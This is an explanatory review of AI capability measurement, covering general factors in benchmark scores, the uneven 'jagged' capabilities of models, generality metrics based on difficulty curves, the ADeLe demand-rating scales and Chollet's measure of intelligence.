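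Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models' benchmark scores differ beyond general capability. The first component explained about half of the variance, with positive and fairly even weights on all the benchmarks. The second was only borderline distinguishable from the components of random data. Models scored higher on it if they did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing jobs in a simulated company, and lower if they did well at understanding video and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as Claude's. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

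A single index works much less well when it covers people as well as models. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore estimates four abilities for each model and each type of person: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. These estimates predicted scores held back from the calculation much better than a single index did.

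However, only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score. Repeated runs produced different axes unless extra assumptions were added, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. The result is good evidence that a single number loses information, but weaker evidence for these four axes in particular. The mismatch between puzzles and science questions also supports Legg and Hutter's worry about giving machines tests designed for people.

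### Why the scores rise together

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. A high general score is a good sign in either world for tasks on which developers have spent money, but only in the deep world is it a good sign for a task that no developer has thought about.

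Scale could link the scores even if neither explanation contributes much, because larger models tend to do better at most things. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, with the steepest gains up to about 10 billion parameters. Squaring the correlation suggests that a linear relationship with size accounts for about 29% of the variation between models on the factor. This probably understates the effect of scale, since a parameter count doesn't reflect how much text and computing power went into training.

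Time has a similar effect. Later models are better at almost everything, so any sample that covers several years will show strong correlations between benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the trend over release dates from each benchmark's scores and repeats the analysis. The first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.71. Progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor, but not all of it.

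Shared training data may also explain why scores on different tasks rise together, and it is hard to control for. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has absorbed more of it will know more law, medicine and programming. This is close to Thomson's account, in which test scores correlate because the tests draw on many of the same small skills, but here the shared elements are passages of text. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the general score still predicts the result. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

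The choice of benchmarks also matters. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from a single multiple-choice exam, and their three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, which makes them nearly the same test. None of the twelve involved spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledged that similarity among the tests may have inflated the factor, so they declined to call it artificial general intelligence.

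Correlations between tasks were much weaker in a group of programs built outside this common recipe. Hernández-Orallo analysed the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, which tested programs on games they had not seen before. He treated five levels of each of 49 games as 245 separate tasks and compared the 23 programs that took part. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and only 58% of the pairs were positively correlated. Most of the programs did better at particular kinds of game, and doing well at one game was a poor predictor of doing well at another. Testing a set of programs on a set of tasks therefore does not always produce a positive manifold, even in a contest designed to reward generality.

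I think language models fall somewhere between having one general ability and having many abilities that developers improved separately. The common factor in their benchmark scores remains after controlling for release date and holds across quite different categories of benchmark, which would be a strange coincidence if developers had worked on each ability separately. But the Claude pattern suggests that a developer's priorities also affect the scores, and nobody has run the test on truly unfamiliar tasks that would distinguish the two explanations.

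### Does the factor weaken among stronger systems?

Spearman also noticed that scores on different tests were less strongly correlated among more able people. In one comparison, the average correlation was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal group. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One explanation is that a shortage of some central resource limits a person's performance on every task, while people with enough of it differ in their particular skills.

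The law may be partly a statistical artifact. Able groups often vary less in overall ability, which leaves less variation for a general factor to explain. The tests may also be too easy to challenge able people. When Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the other, the effect reversed, and the abler group had the higher correlations.

If correlations between tasks weakened with ability in AI too, a single index would become a poorer guide as models improved. Hernández-Orallo looked for this pattern among the game-playing programs by sorting them from worst to best and calculating the correlations within overlapping groups. He found no clear trend. When he matched harder tasks to more capable programs, the correlations rose somewhat with ability, but most of the increases were too uncertain to support a conclusion. A second study, with very simple programs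 acting in artificial worlds, also found no weakening. The competition data are limited evidence, though, because the average correlation was only about 0.1 and could not fall much further.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first component accounts for less of the variance in newer language models' scores on four benchmarks. Its share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. The last group included the first models trained to reason at length before answering, which improved more at hard mathematics than at recalling facts. Specialisation is a plausible explanation for the decline, but the evidence comes from very few models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component must account for at least a third of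 the variance even if the scores are random. The paper describes the later split as unconfirmed.

As a second sign of specialisation, the same paper reports mostly negative correlations, averaging −0.24, between what remains of the five benchmark scores after the general factor is removed. Much of this follows from the arithmetic. If the general factor weights the five tests almost equally, each model's remainders add up to nearly zero, so a high remainder on one test has to be offset by lower ones on others. With equal variances, the average correlation would then be about −0.25 whether or not any model had specialised. The remaining positive correlations, between hard mathematics and graduate science and between school arithmetic and programming, are better evidence of specialisation.

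The 75% figure for 156 models suggests that a strong general factor persisted in 2026. It is unclear whether the factor is slowly weakening at the frontier. Comparisons among the best few models will be the least reliable evidence on this, because their scores are often close together.

### Unevenness within one system

A model can still be better at some tasks than at others. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment in which management consultants did realistic work with and without AI assistance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) reports that AI assistance greatly improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. The experiment popularised the phrase "jagged frontier" for the irregular boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. It measured people working with an AI system of that time, so some of the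 harm may have come from consultants trusting bad advice.

Newer systems are far more capable but still uneven across tasks. According to Stanford's annual AI Index, quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably tell the time.

Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, studied unevenness within a single kind of work. They wrote 155 open-ended questions in six sciences, such as how to detect a new fundamental force, and asked models to keep proposing ideas. A run ended when a new idea was too similar to an earlier one or no longer made sense, according to another language model and a measure of textual similarity. The score was the number of ideas, which measures variety more than scientific merit.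 They tested 19 models, or 30 counting versions with different amounts of reasoning separately.

Scores on these questions correlated at 0.76 with scores on a similar test of everyday creativity. That is a strong relationship, but about 42% of the variation in one score is not explained by the other, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. Individual models also did better in some sciences than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did well on condensed matter physics and worse on nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest on neuroscience and weaker on fundamental physics.

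Mathur and colleagues also found that stronger models varied more from question to question, giving many ideas on some and very few on others. These raw ranges can't show whether stronger models are more uneven in proportion to their ability, because higher scores also widen the range. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of one agent that scores 3, 3, 2, 3 and another that scores 6, 6, 4, 6. The second has the larger variance only because its scores are twice as big. Similarly, the best model in the creativity study averaged about 35 ideas per question and GPT-4o about 10, so the best model's range would be wider even if the two had the same relative strengths. The ranges do show that a user of a strong model faces larger absolute differences, which may be what matters to someone who wants ideas.

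### What a user faces without a map

Gans turns unevenness into a problem about information. In his model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes along the line as a random walk would, so neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers but can differ abruptly. The AI system knows the right answer at scattered points, placed at random with an average density λ (here a measure of coverage, unrelated to the loadings above). Between two known points it makes the best available guess, a straight line from one answer to the other. Its expected squared error at task *x*, between known points *x*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ₊₁, is

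$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x - x_i)(x_{i+1} - x)}{x_{i+1} - x_i}$$

The error, σ², is zero at each known point and greatest midway between two neighboring points. Its average over the gap between them is one sixth of the gap's length. A user gains 1 − σ²/*q* by relying on the system and nothing by doing without it, where *q* is high if mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch.

Users know roughly how good the system is on average but not where the gaps are. Gans compares them to people crossing a bridge that alternates between safe 2-metre spans and sagging 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but walkers spend 80% of their journey on the long ones, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. With randomly placed points, the average gap around a user's task is exactly twice the average gap. A user who doesn't know where the gaps are should therefore rely on the system only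 if *q* is at least 1/(3λ), which is twice the threshold calculated from the ordinary average.

Doubling the density of known points halves the gaps on average, so errors shrink everywhere. But the gaps' relative sizes stay the same, and most of users' tasks still fall in the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain how surprising failures can persist while benchmark scores improve. Users who knew where the gaps were would do much better, because they could use the system only in the short ones. They would benefit even from a system too unreliable to use without that knowledge. Users can learn where the gaps are from experience, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

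These results are deduced from the model's assumptions, without data. The predicted doubling of the error users experience also depends on a benchmark that counts each gap once, regardless of length. Most benchmarks score individual questions, and if those questions resembled users' own, the average would already give long gaps their proper weight. The assumption that gaps fall at random is also doubtful, because developers have good reason to fill the gaps their customers often encounter. But a map of the gaps would still be valuable to users if both assumptions were wrong.

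### A strong factor and an uneven model

Gans's model also suggests how a general factor can exist even when each system is uneven. If such systems differ in their density of known points, the denser ones will usually score higher on any broad category of task. Scores will therefore correlate across categories, and a general factor will appear, but each system will still have its own gaps.

A smaller invented example makes the point with exact numbers. Three models take four tests:

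| Model | Contracts | Summaries | Reading clocks | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose model B beats model A by 20 points on every test, and model C beats B by 10. Scores on every pair of tests then correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the variance. If a new model, D, scores 40 on contracts, between A and B, the factor predicts that D will score between them on every other test too. But suppose all three original models do worst at reading clocks, and even C misreads half. The analyst subtracts each test's average score before calculating the correlations, so the factor can predict which model is better but not which tasks a model will fail.

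Putting the averages back improves the predictions a good deal. Every model in the table scores 10 points lower on clocks than on contracts, so D should score about 30 on clocks. The Epoch index makes this kind of prediction when it uses both a benchmark's difficulty and a model's capability. The method works for weaknesses that models share, but it would fail for a model E that scored 60 on contracts, 50 on summaries, 90 on clocks and 100 on programming. E has the same average as C, 75, but is weak on summaries rather than clocks. Mathur and colleagues found that teams of different models produced more ideas than any single member, as we would expect if real models have at least some weaknesses that the others don't share.

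A user could avoid the clocks that C misreads only if C's mistakes depended on something visible in the clock, such as how hard it is to read.

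## Are systems whose failures follow difficulty easier to predict?

When a system fails only on harder instances, users who can tell which ones are hard can handle those themselves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built their 2021 measure of generality on this pattern and claimed that systems that fit it are more predictable. The claim is largely right, but a system can also be highly predictable without fitting the pattern.

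### From a success curve to a generality score

The measure requires a difficulty score for each instance. The score can come from the instance itself, such as the number of digits in a sum, or from how often people or other systems get the instance wrong. An evaluator then groups a system's results by difficulty and works out the success rate in each group. A plot of these rates against difficulty is the system's agent characteristic curve, ψ(*h*), where *h* is the difficulty and ψ (psi) is the success rate, from 0 to 1.

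An agent with uneven scores across tasks can still be the more general one when judged by its curve. In the paper's opening example, two agents each answer 24 questions, four in each of six tasks, and both average 0.625. One agent fails two tasks completely, but it is consistently good on easy questions and gets much worse on harder ones. The other looks more general because it has similar scores on all six tasks, but it fails about equally often at every level of difficulty, because it gets everything in one subject area wrong.

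Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5, in the same units as difficulty. The area gives every level of difficulty the same weight, however many questions a test has at that level. Adding easy questions to a test therefore raises a system's average score but does not change its capability.

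The next quantity, the first moment, counts successes for more when they are on harder instances:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

Dividing *M* by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the system's successes. For the system that solves everything up to 5, this average is 2.5, exactly half of its capability. No other curve with the same area can have a lower average, because this system's successes are already as far towards the easy end as they can go. Spread is a measure of the excess over that minimum:

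$$S = \sqrt{\left(\frac{2M}{\Psi} - \Psi\right)\Psi} = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}$$

Multiplying by Ψ and taking the square root puts the result back into units of difficulty. Generality is 1/*S*, so it is infinite for a system with no spread. If the difficulties come from the instances themselves, the calculation uses only one system's results, whereas the general factor is defined only for a group of systems.

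### Three systems with the same capability

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and three systems all have a capability of 5. The orderly system solves everything up to 5 and nothing above it. The patchy system solves half the instances at every level. The inverted system fails everything up to 5 and solves everything above it.

| System | First moment, *M* | Spread, *S* | Generality, 1/*S* |
|---|---|---|---|
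| Orderly | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Patchy | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Inverted | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

For the patchy system, for example, *M* is half of 10²/2, or 25, so *S* is √(50 − 25) = 5. The inverted system has the largest spread that any system with a capability of 5 can have on this scale.

Spreads from tests with different difficulty scales aren't directly comparable, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also defined a normalised generality. It should be 1 for the orderly system, 0 for the patchy one and −1 for the inverted one. Their formula compares a system's spread with that of a flat curve and an inverted curve of the same capability:

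$$s = \sqrt{\frac{S^2 - S_{\text{flat}}^2}{S_{\text{max}}^2 - S_{\text{flat}}^2}}$$

Normalised generality is then −*s*. As printed, the formula doesn't work for the orderly system, because the fraction is (0 − 25)/(50 − 25) = −1, which has no real square root. The same problem arises for every system with less spread than a flat curve. The formula seems to need a signed root, which takes the root of the number without its minus sign and then restores the sign. Leaving out the root would also give 1, 0 and −1 for these three systems, but would change the values in between. A system with capability 5 and spread 3 would have a normalised generality of 0.8 with the signed root and 0.64 with no root.

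Dhar and colleagues print a different formula for spread:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the system's successes, *M*/Ψ. The formula measures how far the successes lie from that average, whether the average is low or high. The orderly and inverted systems each have a solid block of successes five units wide, so their spread is the same, about 3.23. By this formula, a system that fails everything easy is therefore exactly as general as one that solves everything easy. Dhar and colleagues describe a small spread as success "concentrated on the easier portion of the domain", which is true of the 2021 formula but not of theirs.

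Their version gives the patchy system a larger spread, 6.45, but it is not a better guide to predictability. A system that solves everything from 0 to 10 has a spread of 9.13, even though no system could be easier to predict.

### Does a small spread make a system predictable?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues based their claim about predictability on two properties of fully general systems, those with no spread. Task transitivity means that a system that solves one task also solves every easier task. Agent transitivity means that, of two such systems, the more capable one solves every task the less capable one solves. A company could therefore replace a fully general system with a more capable one and be sure that it would still solve every task the old one did, which ordinary software upgrades don't guarantee.

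They concluded that people can more easily foresee which tasks a general agent will manage and which it will fail, as long as they can measure how difficult the tasks are. This is correct for a system with no spread, because anyone who knows its capability and the difficulty of an instance can predict the result with certainty.

Real curves tend to slope down gradually. If a curve starts at 1 and only falls, we can treat the system as having a threshold that varies from instance to instance, and as solving an instance whenever the threshold is above the difficulty. Capability is then the average threshold, and spread is the threshold's standard deviation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove the result about spread for normally distributed thresholds, but the algebra works for any distribution of positive thresholds.

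Spread matters because users usually want much better than even odds. Suppose two models both succeed half the time at difficulty 4.3 and have S-shaped (logistic) curves, one with a spread of 0.6 and the other with a spread of 1.8. The model with the smaller spread succeeds 95% of the time at difficulty 3.3, while the other reaches 95% only at 1.4 or below. Their capabilities are almost identical, but a user who needs 95% reliability can give the low-spread model much harder tasks.

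The inverted system shows that a system can be predictable without a small spread. It is the least general of the three, but a forecaster who has seen its curve can predict every result, for a Brier score of 0, the same as for the orderly system. For the patchy system, a forecaster who knows only difficulty can do no better than say 50% every time, for a Brier score of 0.25.

A specialist can be just as predictable. Say a system answers every question about French and none about chemistry, on a test with equal numbers of each at every level of difficulty. Its curve is flat at one half, so its spread is 5, the same as the patchy system's. Anyone who knows the subject of each question can still predict every result, even though difficulty alone gives only even odds.

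The metric therefore measures how well a system fits the expectation that it will do better on easy questions than on hard ones. This is still worth measuring because people have that expectation. Anyone who saw the inverted system prove a hard theorem would probably trust it to add up a shopping bill. To predict its performance correctly, they would also need to have seen its record on easy questions, and most users never see a system's full record.

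### People, programs and rats

The 2021 experiments applied the metric to people, animals and the AI programs of the time. None tested a large language model, so they are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI, but they show what orderly and disorderly failures look like.

In one test, 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters. Levin's Kt measured the difficulty of each series by combining the length of a program that produces it with that program's running time. Most people had higher generality than many of the programs. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions, which take regular steps through the alphabet, did very well overall but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for and missed simple series of other kinds. These programs resemble the French specialist, because their failures would have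 looked much less erratic to someone who first checked whether the series followed an arithmetic progression.

The object recognition test used results from people, rhesus macaques and six neural networks. Participants saw a distorted picture of an object for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. People had the highest generality and capability, and the network GoogLeNet v3 came second on both. People and monkeys, but none of the networks, had a success rate above 0.6 on all the least distorted pictures. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned that the test's narrow range of difficulty may have produced much of the 0.92 correlation between capability and normalised generality.

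People were more general in some tests, but in one that used simple artificial environments, basic learning programs were more general than people and about as capable.

Some people also failed in an unexpected order. Of 496 people who attempted a set of 23 mazes, about 13% had negative normalised generality, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. With so few mazes per person, some of these cases could be due to chance. Other people may have used a strategy that suited only some mazes, such as always staying near the middle. No single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variance in the maze results, yet some individuals were very general. One person's failures can therefore follow difficulty closely even when the group has no strong general factor.

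The rat experiment gives the clearest example of a difficulty scale that didn't help prediction. In the odour span task, a rat has to tell a new smell from those it has already met, and the number of smells to remember keeps growing, up to about 70 in this experiment. Researchers often score a rat by its span, the number of correct choices it makes in a row from the start, minus one. Scoring this way assumes that a rat's memory works perfectly until it is full and then fails. But for most of the ten rats, the success rate changed little as the number of smells grew, with errors well before any supposed limit and successes well beyond it. Knowing a rat's capability and how many smells it had to remember therefore did little to predict whether it would choose correctly on the next trial.

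### The result depends on the difficulty scale

A flat curve might mean that a system fails at random, or that the difficulty scale is the wrong one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried two scales on the same 419 programs, which sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. On the first scale, a flower is difficult if many of the ten flowers most like it belong to other species. On the second, it is difficult if a decision tree needs many steps to classify it. Switching from the first scale to the second raised average normalised generality from 0.75 to 0.84, changed the correlation between generality and capability from −0.32 to 0.11, and changed which program was the most general.

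Taking difficulty from a group's own results causes another problem. If an instance counts as difficult because many members of the group fail it, the group's average success must fall as difficulty rises, which guarantees some generality. In the 2021 results, groups whose difficulties were derived in broadly this way mostly had an average normalised generality between 0.73 and 0.91. The values were between 0.28 and 0.54 for the letter, object, maze and odour tests, where difficulty came from the instances themselves. The one low figure in the first set, 0.41 for a chess tournament, may be a copying error. Both of that tournament's printed statistics are identical to those for the letter series, and according to the accompanying text, it had the higher generality of two tournaments.

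### Rating each question's demands

A single scale can't distinguish the French specialist from the patchy system, and a scale made for mazes doesn't work for chemistry. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating every question on the same eighteen scales, one for each kind of demand a question might make.

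Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday facts. The other two measure features that can make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question, or something close to it, is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the task. For example, a system that gets simple additions right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right, although no single addition is any harder.

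Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, and each level has a written description and three example questions. In a well-known psychology puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also record a nineteenth number, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess is wrong. It is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

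Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The five then settled on consensus ratings, which correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 on average. This shows that people and the model applied the scales in much the same way, but not that the levels are correct. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true answer to check the levels against, so a more important test is whether the ratings predict success.

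The ratings also showed that a benchmark's name can mislead people who use its score to predict performance on other work. A set of civil service exam questions, presented as a test of logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model could fail it without being bad at logic.

### From ratings to ability profiles

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against each kind of demand. A question that is easy in one respect may be hard in another. To limit the effect of other demands on each plot, they counted a question at level 3 for natural science, for example, only if none of its other demands was above 3. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the remaining results and defined the model's ability as the level at which it had a 50% chance of success. For a reasonably steep curve, this level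 is almost the same as the area under the curve, so ability here is close to the 2021 definition of capability, applied to one demand at a time.

One of the models, Llama-3.1-405B, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on about 3,800 questions. Its average score on those questions was 62%. Repeating the hardest ones several hundred times would bring the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, since the success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same. Unlike a factor score, the ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

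A model's profile is the set of its eighteen abilities, which users can compare with a question's demands. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example of a model with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2. The model will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales, because its second ability is at level 2 and the question requires level 4. Profiles also work well for the French specialist, whose curve is flat on one overall scale. Its profile shows a high ability for French and a low one for chemistry, and a user can predict its performance from both.

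How steeply success fell as questions became more demanding depended on the kind of demand. The curves for attention, and for recognising the limits of one's knowledge, were steep and similar across models. A model's ability on these scales was a good guide to its success on questions that demanded much more or much less than that ability. The curves for social science knowledge were flatter, so the level of demand predicted success less well. A model's failures can therefore follow difficulty more closely on some kinds of demand than on others, and a single generality score would not show this difference.

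Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The finding about other minds is less secure because it rests on only about 300 questions.

### Predicting single answers

To test how well the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of the 15 models, using the nineteen numbers for each question. They compared each with two assessors that used the question's wording. One converted the words into embeddings, lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to appear together. The other was a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained further to predict success from the text.

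Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A perfect assessor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A model's average score also gives 0.5, because it provides the same forecast for every question. These are the results from the March 2025 preprint, averaged over the models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

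| Assessor's information | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

For familiar tasks, the assessors trained on nine tenths of the questions and predicted the rest. The assessor that used demand ratings did no better than the trained language model on these tasks, but it trained in four seconds on a laptop processor, while the language model took 300 hours on a specialised chip (leaving aside the work of rating the questions). Demand ratings did have an advantage when Zhou and colleagues held back whole tasks or benchmarks from training. On new benchmarks, the assessor based on embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, presumably because it had learnt which words went with success in its training questions, and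 those associations did not help elsewhere.

The probabilities from the demand ratings were also closer to the actual success rates. On new benchmarks, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for those from the trained language model. This matters when setting a cut-off, such as sending a question to a person whenever the predicted chance of success is below 90%.

With an AUROC of 0.75, the assessor ranks the failure above the success in about one of every four pairs. The assessor would help a user decide which answers to check first, but wouldn't justify leaving the others unchecked if mistakes had serious consequences. Some of its performance may also come from features that matter more in tests than in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues expected atypicality, volume and unguessability to account for an important part of predictability, but few people ask chatbots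 multiple-choice questions, where a system can guess from the options.

On new benchmarks, prediction was noticeably worse for reasoning models. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. This may be because the failures of reasoning models depend less on the rated demands. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that the test had too few very hard questions. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and an assessor can't learn much about a model's limits if few questions reach them. We can't tell from these results which explanation is right, and the shortage of hard questions would be worse with newer, stronger models.

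Predicting success may also not require all eighteen scales. Zhou and colleagues found that six predicted it almost as well, and that some of the scales were highly correlated with one another. The full set may still help explain a failure, since knowing that a model lacks knowledge of chemistry rather than skill in logic helps a user decide what to do next.

### Extensions of the demand scales

*Nature* published the study in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*). Since the 2025 preprint, other researchers have used the scales for other purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses sixteen of them to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a full benchmark. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings in work on measuring AI systems' propensities as well as their capabilities. Neither paper repeats the original test, and the main evidence that the ratings help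 on unfamiliar benchmarks is still Zhou and colleagues' own experiment, with models released by early 2025.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) propose judging every benchmarking method by how efficiently it lets people predict performance on unseen tasks. They collected results for 65 models on 109,564 questions for this purpose. Trying the demand scales on a collection of that size would be a much harder test than trying them on 15 models and 20 benchmarks.

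Level 4 for logic and level 4 for social science come from separate written descriptions, so they may not be equally hard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to make the levels comparable. It starts from questions with known human success rates, uses a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly, and converts that share into a level on a logarithmic scale. If one-tenth as many people could answer questions at each successive level, a question that one person in a hundred could answer would be at level 2 in any subject. This would make the scales easier to compare, but the estimates depend on how the language model extrapolates from the people who took the tests to everyone else.

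*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the same scales to the demands of people's jobs, and warns that the available questions are mostly text. They include little long-term planning, interactive use of tools or interpretation of images and sound, where current systems appear weakest and differ most from one another. The profiles also describe models on their own, while many companies now use agents. An agent's model works through a harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and attempts. If the harness loses a file halfway through a job, a very able model may fail at something easy, and the user could not have predicted the failure from the job's demand ratings.

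## How is human-like flexibility measured, and does it help prediction?

An ability profile records what a system could do when tested, while human-like flexibility is about what it could learn to do next. Many attempts to measure this flexibility go back to Chollet (2019), who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers should judge a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills rather than by the skills it already has.

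### Skill can be bought

Chollet starts from the claim that developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. One way is to build in knowledge, as a programmer did in the 1960s when he wrote a program to solve geometric analogies of the kind found in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the program only stored the programmer's own solution to the puzzles.

They can also produce skill by supplying more data. Given unlimited recordings of a video game, a table that looks up the most similar recorded situation and repeats the action stored there could master that game and still be useless at any other. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat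 it.

This matters for prediction because a skill that is good evidence of wider ability in a person may not be in a program. A strong chess player must have learnt the game, and whatever helped them learn it probably helps them learn other things. A program may have acquired its skill in a completely different way, so playing chess brilliantly doesn't show that it could quickly learn a company's stock system.

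### From local to extreme generalisation

Chollet ranks systems by how much a new situation can differ from earlier ones before the system fails. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position doesn't generalise at all, because no position can be new to it. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new examples of a known kind, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. An example would be a robot that could make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

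Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, humans and perhaps some other animals were the only examples. Chollet calls broad generalisation "flexibility" and extreme generalisation over the range of human tasks "generality", so human-like flexibility is closer to his "generality".

A task can also be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who may have prepared the system for it. Chollet therefore wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

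### What the formula rewards

The formula needs a scope, meaning a set of tasks and a value for each. Chollet rejects the idea of intelligence over all possible environments, which Legg and Hutter tried to measure, because even human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He therefore uses human tasks as the scope.

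The other ingredients are priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour that succeeded in training falls short of what the test requires.

Chollet uses points on a line to illustrate how the shortest summary of past data may leave out information the learner will need later. A learner is told that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly.

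He expresses these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Let *H*(Sol) be the length of the shortest program that solves a task well enough, and let *H*(Sol | *x*) be the length still needed when *x* is already available. Then

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{Train}, \text{IS}_0)}{H(\text{Sol})}, \qquad P = \frac{H(\text{Sol}) - H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{IS}_0)}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

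IS₀ is the system before training, and Train is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither supplies. (Chollet describes it as the share that they "explain", but his formula gives the remainder.) *P* is the share that the system's priors supply. *E*, experience, is the total of how much each piece of training data could have reduced the system's uncertainty about the solution, also as a share of *H*(Sol).

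Intelligence over the scope is then

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

where θ is the level of skill required on task *T*, ω is the value of reaching it, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of a course of training *C* that gets the system to that level. In words, the formula rewards a system for reaching a useful level of skill, on tasks that differ from its training, after starting with little relevant knowledge and receiving little relevant information.

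Suppose two learners with priors of 0.1 both master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One learns the relevant information the first time it sees it, so its experience is 0.3. The other has to see all of it three times, so its experience is 0.9. If both are certain to succeed, the fraction is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the fast learner and 0.6/1.0 = 0.6 for the slow one.

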